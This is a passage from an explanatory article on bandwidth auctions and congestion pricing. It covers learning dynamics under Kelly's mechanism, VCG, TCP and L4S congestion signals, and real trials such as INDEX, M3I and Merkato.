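| Dual averaging, shrinking steps | Not reached | Not reached |

Dual averaging with shrinking steps still gave users about the same payoff as with fixed steps. Once bids are fairly close to equilibrium, moving them closer hardly changes anyone's payoff.

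### When users follow different rules

On a real network, users would probably not all choose the same software. The paper also simulates ten otherwise identical users split between two bidding rules, and finds that bids may fail to converge to the equilibrium. When nine users follow best response and one follows gradient descent or dual averaging, that one user's bids keep oscillating and its payoff repeatedly drops. When the users are split between gradient descent and dual averaging, bids converge if at least two users follow each rule, but oscillate if only one user follows either rule.

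Average payoffs change much less than the bids do. On a scale from 0 to 1, payoffs stay between 0.64 and 0.67 in every mixture, compared with about 0.655 at equilibrium. Users who follow best response do slightly better than at equilibrium. But best response is the only one of the three rules without a general guarantee of low regret, so its users have no such guarantee if others behave unexpectedly. The simulations cover only identical users with logarithmic valuations, and the paper leaves a theory of mixed rules to future work.

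### Welfare while users are still learning

Caragiannis and colleagues simulate users of the α-proportional mechanism who learn with Hedge, another rule with low regret. A user following Hedge gives every possible bid a weight, raises the weights of bids that would have done well, and picks its next bid at random according to the weights. The possible bids run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

In the runs where α matters most, one user has a value per unit between 0.9 and 1 and the others have values between 0 and 0.1. All valuations are linear, and average welfare is:

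| α | 2 users | 5 users | 10 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.911 | 0.948 | 0.922 |
| 0.25 | 0.956 | 0.901 | 0.877 |
| 0.5 | 0.918 | 0.847 | 0.807 |
| 1 (Kelly) | 0.829 | 0.639 | 0.504 |

With ten users, lowering α from 1 to 0.1 raises average welfare from 0.504 to 0.922. But 0.504 is too low to be the equilibrium welfare. The operator could give the whole link to the high-value user, so the maximum welfare is at least 0.9. Equilibrium welfare is at least 75 percent of the maximum, and therefore at least 0.675. The averages must include a lot of play away from equilibrium.

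In a typical case, where the high value is 0.95 and the others run from 0.01 to 0.09 in steps of 0.01, equilibrium welfare is about 0.88 under Kelly's mechanism and 0.94 with α = 0.1. So the equilibria account for only a small part of the difference between 0.504 and 0.922. Before users have learned anything, they bid at random and each gets a tenth of the link on average, so welfare is about 0.14 whatever α is. The rest of the difference probably comes from how quickly users move away from random bids.

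The steps between bids may matter too. In the typical case, only one low-value user bids at the Kelly equilibrium, and that bid is about 0.007, below the smallest positive bid in the simulation. According to *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games*, earlier work proved that with linear valuations and Kelly's rule, each user's average payoff approaches its equilibrium payoff if all users follow rules with low regret. More rounds and finer steps should therefore bring the Kelly results closer to equilibrium.

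When all ten users' values come from the same range, 0 to 1, the choice of α makes almost no difference. With linear valuations, average welfare is between 0.800 and 0.814 for all four values of α, and is highest under Kelly's mechanism. An operator has the most to gain from a low α when one user values bandwidth far more than the rest do.

### Whether people follow a dominant strategy

In theory, users of VCG have nothing to learn, because an honest report is best whatever the others do. But the experiments by Cason and Kagel and their colleagues showed that people don't always recognise a dominant strategy. Kagel's bidders only had to name the value of one item, which is easier than reporting a whole valuation function for bandwidth.

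Users may not learn to correct small mistakes, because these lower their payoffs so little. If user 2 in the two-user example overstates its valuation by 20 percent and user 1 is honest, user 2's payoff under VCG falls only from 0.236 to 0.229, and welfare falls by 0.3 percent. If both users overstate by 20 percent, the split does not change, but they pay 20 percent more.

Large overstatements are more dangerous because they can keep other users off the link, as in the bluffs described earlier. Syrgkanis and Tardos can guarantee a fraction of the maximum welfare in second-price auctions only by assuming that nobody bids above their value. Kelly's mechanism does not need this assumption, because every user pays its full bid, including any excess.

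## Where have these ideas been tried on networks?

Most Internet traffic already shares links through algorithms that solve a problem like Kelly's, but nobody pays the prices. A few trials have charged people for bandwidth, mostly at prices the network set, and the best-known commercial auction seems to have fallen out of use. Other bandwidth auctions exist only in simulations, where researchers have to invent the users' valuations.

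### TCP's built-in valuation function

A sender using the classic version of TCP has a window, which is the number of packets it may have in transit at once. It adds one packet to the window every round trip and halves the window when it detects a loss. If the window is W, each packet that arrives adds 1/W to it and each lost packet removes W/2. When the network loses a small fraction p of the packets, these changes balance at W = √(2/p). With a round trip of T seconds, the sender's rate is x = W/T, so

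p = 2/(T²x²).

If p is treated as a price, a price-taking user buys bandwidth until U′(x) = p, and a user with the valuation function U(x) = −2/(T²x) would choose exactly this rate. TCP therefore behaves roughly like the α = 2 fairness rule. Routers raise the price by dropping more packets as congestion grows, and senders respond much as they do in Kelly's primal algorithm.

For example, a sender with a round trip of 0.1 seconds and a loss rate of 1 percent has a window of about 14 packets and sends 141 packets per second. If the loss rate rises to 4 percent, the sender's rate halves. Another sender on the same link with a round trip of 0.02 seconds sends five times as fast, because its built-in function has 25 times the weight.

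The software's designers chose this function, and it is the same for a video call and an overnight backup. CUBIC, a newer version of TCP that most operating systems now use by default, responds differently to losses and behaves more like α = 4/3, but its function doesn't depend on the user's needs either. The resulting rates are roughly efficient for the built-in functions, whatever the users' own valuations.

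### Gaining bandwidth with parallel connections

Because TCP controls each connection separately, a user can get more bandwidth by opening several. If two users with equal round-trip times share a link and open one connection each, each gets half the link. If user 1 opens four connections while user 2 keeps one, user 1 gets 0.8 of the link. This happens to be the efficient split in the two-user example, but user 2 could then take 0.8 by opening 16 connections. Extra connections are free, so both users have a reason to keep adding them, just as both raised their free reports to the cap at the start.

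Bob Briscoe, a network researcher at BT, made this a central objection to equal rates per connection in *Flow Rate Fairness: Dismantling a Religion* (2007). He argued that fairness should concern people and the costs they impose on one another. He also argued that equal rates ignore how long each user is active. While both are connected, a user who downloads all day gets the same rate as one who downloads for a minute, although the first causes far more congestion.

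Briscoe proposed holding users accountable for their congestion-volume, the amount of their traffic that the network marks or drops. Sending 1 gigabyte when the network marks 1 percent of traffic adds 10 megabytes to a user's total, while sending 10 gigabytes at night, when the network marks 0.01 percent, adds only 1 megabyte. Opening more connections no longer gives a user free bandwidth, because the total covers all of them. An operator could charge for each marked megabyte, which would amount to Kelly's congestion price, or give each user a monthly allowance.

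Sally Floyd and Mark Allman replied in *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic* (2008). They defended roughly equal rates per connection as a useful goal for ordinary traffic, because it requires little from the network's equipment and no system of charges. They accepted that pricing and priority could be useful additions but didn't want them to replace the simple service.

The two sides disagree partly about how difficult it would be to enforce equal sharing between people. Someone who opens parallel connections does get more than an equal share, but to prevent this the network must measure the congestion each user causes. On the Internet, the computers at the ends of a path receive information about congestion along it, but the networks in between get only part of that information. Briscoe proposed that packets carry a forecast of the congestion ahead of them, which would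 have required changing the Internet protocol.

### Newer congestion signals

L4S, a set of standards that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, keeps delays short by having routers mark packets early and often, before long queues form. A simple L4S sender adds one packet to its window per round trip and removes half a packet for each mark. These balance at two marks per round trip, so if routers mark a fraction p of packets, the rate is

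x = (2/T)/p.

This is Kelly's rule, under which a user who spends w at price λ gets w/λ. The sender acts as if it had a budget of 2/T marks per second, where T is the round-trip time, or 100 marks per second when T is 0.02 seconds. Its built-in valuation function is therefore logarithmic, as in Kelly's mechanism, but the protocol sets the bid and nobody pays it. A user can double this budget by opening a second connection.

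### Priorities set by the operator

Google's BwE system, which the company's engineers described in 2015, allocates bandwidth on the links between its data centres. The operator sets a bandwidth function for each application, which gives the application's rate at every level of a common scale. The system raises the level until the links are full.

Suppose customer traffic gets 0.4 units of bandwidth per unit of level, up to 0.6, while backups get nothing until level 1 and then 0.5 per unit above that. A link of capacity 1 fills at level 1.8, where customer traffic gets 0.6 and backups get 0.4. If a fault cuts capacity to 0.5, the link fills at level 1.11, where customer traffic gets 0.444 and backups get 0.056.

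On a single link, a bandwidth function works like a demand curve, and raising the level is like lowering the price. Across several links, BwE follows a form of max-min fairness, so an application doesn't get less just because its route crosses several full links. The operator decides how much each application matters, so the system doesn't have to elicit honest valuations. This is easier inside one company than among independent customers, although a team could still overstate the importance of its traffic to the people who set the functions.

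### Selling speed at Berkeley

The Internet Demand Experiment (INDEX) charged people for bandwidth at prices that the researchers set and varied over time. *Demand for different qualities of service for Internet access* (Chu and Altmann, 2000) describes about 70 participants, all faculty, staff or students of the University of California, Berkeley, who chose connection speeds of up to 128 kilobits per second from a menu and paid for what they used. Because no participant could influence a price, the experiment measured how price-taking users respond and tested neither VCG nor Kelly's mechanism.

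Participants responded strongly to prices, though some much more than others. Brookings (2002), summarising Hal Varian's analysis, reports that a price rise of 1 percent reduced demand for the higher speeds by between 2.0 and 3.1 percent. A user with a valuation function of the form a√x reduces its rate by about 2 percent in response, so the functions in the two-user example are at the lower end of this range. A study of households in mid-2001 found a fall of only about 1 percent, which is what a logarithmic function gives. These studies measured how groups of people chose between services, so they are only a rough guide to how one user values different rates.

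Most participants would pay no more than 2 cents for each minute that a faster connection saved them. At that rate, saving ten minutes a day is worth at most 20 cents, which leaves little to cover the cost of meters, bills and bidding software. Varian suggested that the figure, now more than 25 years old, was low because of delays elsewhere on the Internet and a lack of applications that needed high speeds.

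According to *Providing Internet access* (1999), flat-rate pricing wastes resources and makes light users subsidise heavy ones. Participants sent much more data when extra use was free, but Chu and Altmann found that they preferred a flat rate for basic service, with the option to pay for more speed when they wanted it. A network that charged this way could auction only the extra speed.

### Charging for congestion in the M3I project

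The European project Market Managed Multi-service Internet (M3I) came closer to Kelly's mechanism. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists it as a two-year project to build a prototype for market trials, due to end in December 2001. Its partners included BT, HP and several universities, and Briscoe was its technical director.

*A Market Managed Multi-service Internet (M3I)* (Briscoe, Darlagiannis and colleagues, 2003) describes a system in which customers pay a fixed price for each packet that a router marks, so sending costs more as congestion rises, without the operator announcing a new price. Software on the customer's computer monitors the marks and adjusts each task's sending rate according to a policy that describes how the task's value depends on its rate.

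Suppose a file transfer always spends 0.2 per second and has a link of capacity 1 to itself. It uses the whole link at a price of 0.2. If a video call that needs a rate of 0.6 joins, the transfer slows to 0.4, the price rises to 0.5 and the call pays 0.3 per second. Briscoe and colleagues built software that could hold either spending constant, like the transfer, or rate constant, like the call. It could also end a call when its cost passed a limit.

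Such limits can make calls repeatedly leave and rejoin. If the video call will pay at most 0.25 per second, it leaves when the price exceeds that, the price falls back to 0.2, and the call looks affordable again. The two voice calls caused the same problem for Kelly's mechanism. In M3I's second design, a provider at the edge of the network deals with this by selling reservations at a stable price. The provider pays the congestion charges itself and refuses new reservations when the marking rate gets too high, so calls already in progress keep their bandwidth. In the project's experiments, these guarantees were indistinguishable from those of a network in which every router tracks every reservation.

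A third design offered several priority levels at fixed prices. In simulations, this could produce more welfare and more revenue for the provider than a flat fee. Each additional level added less, and Briscoe and colleagues concluded that a provider should offer only two or perhaps three levels.

Customer resistance was a bigger obstacle than the technology. Briscoe and colleagues acknowledge strong evidence that people find constantly changing prices unacceptable, although the project's own experiments found some interest. They thought such prices might suit computers dealing with one another better than people using the network interactively. Their overview gives no participant numbers, prices or results from the user experiments, so the strength of that interest is hard to judge.

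They also left a technical problem unsolved. A file transfer can save money by stopping when marks appear and restarting when they disappear. If many transfers did this at once, traffic could swing between extremes.

### From the progressive second-price auction to Merkato

Jeffrey MacKie-Mason and Hal Varian proposed a "smart market" that would auction bandwidth packet by packet. Each packet would carry a bid, the router would serve the packets with the highest bids, and the sender of each served packet would pay the highest rejected bid. Lazar and Semret (1998), in *Design, Analysis and Simulation of the Progressive Second Price Auction*, point out that sorting packets by bid and keeping accounts for each one might be difficult for routers on fast links.

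Lazar and Semret's auction uses the price-and-quantity bids of Semret's later thesis. It sells larger amounts of capacity, such as a company's private network, and they expected software agents to do the bidding. The auction can charge a small fee for each new bid. An agent then bids again only when it expects to gain more than the fee, so bidding can stop once no agent expects such a gain. On a network, each link runs its own auction, and an agent does best to submit the same bid on every link of its route. Lazar and Semret ran a prototype on the Internet to study how the time bidding took to settle grew with the number of bidders.

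Nemo Semret then founded InvisibleHand Networks, which turned the idea into a commercial platform called Merkato. According to Streaming Media's *Merkato Enables Dynamic, Real-Time Bandwidth Marketplace*, software agents bought bandwidth every five minutes, based on how much a customer needed and was willing to pay. The platform instructed the seller's router to provide it, which took seconds instead of the usual three or four days. Customers paid $250 to join and could then buy as little as a few minutes of bandwidth. One bought a gigabit per second for a three-hour sports broadcast. The article quotes Semret as saying that this would otherwise have required a contract for at least a month.

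The service appealed to companies with occasional peaks because carriers usually measured a customer's traffic throughout the month, ignored the busiest 5 percent of the time, and billed the whole month at the highest remaining rate. Datamation's *Bidding On Bandwidth To Control Costs* describes Gigex, a distributor of game software that normally sent 100 megabits per second but expected 400 after a major release. If the peak lasted three days of a 31-day month, Gigex would pay for 400 megabits per second all month, although its average would be 129. Paying only for actual use would cut the bill by about two thirds at the same unit price.

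Little has been published about Merkato's prices. *Bandwidth on Demand service offering*, an undated online comment by someone who said they worked for the company, gives the recent average as about $125 per month for each megabit per second. At that price, 70 megabits per second would cost $23.52 for two hours and $8,750 for a month.

Other sellers of network capacity were also experimenting with auctions. Channel Futures' *Going Once, Going Twice*, from around 2000, reports that only a handful had been completed and that some deals fell through or needed a lot more work.

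Jeff Wheeler (2010), a network engineer writing on a mailing list for North American network operators, didn't know whether the company behind Merkato still existed. He blamed its difficulties on the cost of keeping enough physical connections to the exchange, and on a shortage of participants that left bandwidth either expensive or too scarce for serious use. He also thought the company's exchange equipment was badly designed. This is one person's opinion, but the problems he describes would affect any short-term bandwidth market, whatever its payment rule. For example, a buyer who wants the option of buying a gigabit for three hours has to keep a connection that can carry it all month.

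No lasting commercial market appears to allocate network bandwidth by VCG, although a private one could exist with little public trace. Merkato's fate is weak evidence about whether VCG payments work, because the available accounts don't cover how users bid or how efficient the allocations were.

### A simulated auction for a supercomputing centre

Scientists sending large files to a supercomputing centre often compete for the same incoming link. *XOR Bidding and Knapsack Formulations for HPC Network Resource Allocation* (Hossain and Ahmed, 2026) simulates hourly auctions for such a link. Hossain and Ahmed based the file sizes and arrival times on ten years of transfer records from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility in the United States, but they did not run the auctions on its network.

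In their model, each experiment can submit a short menu of bids, such as 10 for a rate of 2 gigabytes per second or 7 for a rate of 1, and can win at most one of them. The bids are a few points on the experiment's valuation function. The algorithms they describe are simpler, with one bid for each transfer, which gets either all the bandwidth it needs for the hour or none.

The VCG version has to solve a knapsack problem: finding the most valuable set of transfers that fits the link. All-or-nothing requests can be very hard to allocate on a large network, but this model has only one link. After rounding bandwidth to whole units, the operator can find the best set for each capacity using the best sets for smaller capacities. Solving one hour's auction takes milliseconds to seconds on an ordinary workstation.

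The greedy version ranks transfers by value per unit of bandwidth, as before, and skips any that no longer fit. Every winner pays the same unit price, equal to the highest value per unit among the losing bids. This can charge a winner more than its transfer is worth, as in this case on a link of capacity 1:

| Transfer | Bandwidth needed | Value | Value per unit | Greedy payment | VCG payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
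| A | 0.6 | 6.0 | 10 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 4.8 | 8 | Loses | Loses |
| C | 0.3 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.4 | 0 |

B's transfer doesn't fit alongside A's, but C's does. B's value per unit then sets the price for everyone, so C pays 2.4 for a transfer worth 1.5 and would have done better not to bid.

The simulation doesn't show how users would respond to such payments, because it assumes that everyone bids truthfully. Even under VCG, truthful bidding is a dominant strategy only if each hour's auction is independent of the others. Suppose a transfer is worth 3 to a user now and 2.9 an hour later, and the price will fall from 2 to 0. A user who bids truthfully wins now and gains 1, but would gain 2.9 by waiting.

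Hossain and Ahmed compared the auctions with two versions of first-come, first-served. One makes new transfers queue when there is no room, and the other admits every transfer and slows them all down. Under high load, both auctions cut average and near-worst delays by more than 80 percent. They completed almost all transfers in most cases and made delays much more predictable. On a slow link of 125 megabytes per second under normal load, the slowest 5 percent of transfers took more than 75 hours in the queueing version.

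The reduction in delay may be due as much to file size as to value. Hossain and Ahmed had no data on what each transfer was worth, so they generated values at random, with only a small part of each value depending on the file's size. A 10-gigabyte file and a 1,000-gigabyte file could therefore have similar values, but the smaller one would have nearly a hundred times the value per unit of bandwidth. Both auctions would then favour small files, and serving short jobs first reduces average waiting times even if nobody knows their values. The simulations did not include a rule that serves the smallest files first, so they cannot separate the two effects.

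The greedy auction often achieved slightly more total value than VCG, even though VCG is supposed to find the best set of transfers. Hossain and Ahmed attribute this to the way they generated values, small differences in which transfers each auction admits, and the division of time into hours. The best choice for one hour may not be best for the week, because it affects which transfers are left for later. Rounding bandwidth to whole units can also make the VCG calculation reject a set of transfers that would just fit.

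### Sharing wireless capacity between operators

Some mobile operators have no masts and rent capacity from a company that has them. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* models such operators bidding repeatedly for shares of the company's bandwidth under Kelly's mechanism. The logarithmic valuation functions in the paper's study of learning come from this model.

Each operator divides its bandwidth among its own customers and aims for proportional fairness, so it maximises the sum of the logarithms of their rates. A customer's rate is the operator's bandwidth B multiplied by a factor that depends on the customer's signal and share of the time. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so an operator with N customers has a total of

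N log B + a term that does not depend on B.

The operator's bid affects only the first part. Its valuation function is therefore logarithmic, with a weight equal to its number of customers.

Suppose two operators have 20 and 10 customers. If they take the price as given, they get two thirds and one third of the bandwidth, which is the same amount per customer. If they anticipate their effect on the price, the larger operator lowers its bid more and gets only 58.6 percent. The smaller operator's customers then get 41 percent more bandwidth on average than the larger one's, and the owner of the masts collects 14.1 instead of 30.

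This calculation treats each unit of the logarithm of a customer's rate as worth one unit of money. A real operator would care about what its customers pay and whether they leave for a rival, and neither has to vary with the logarithm of their rate.
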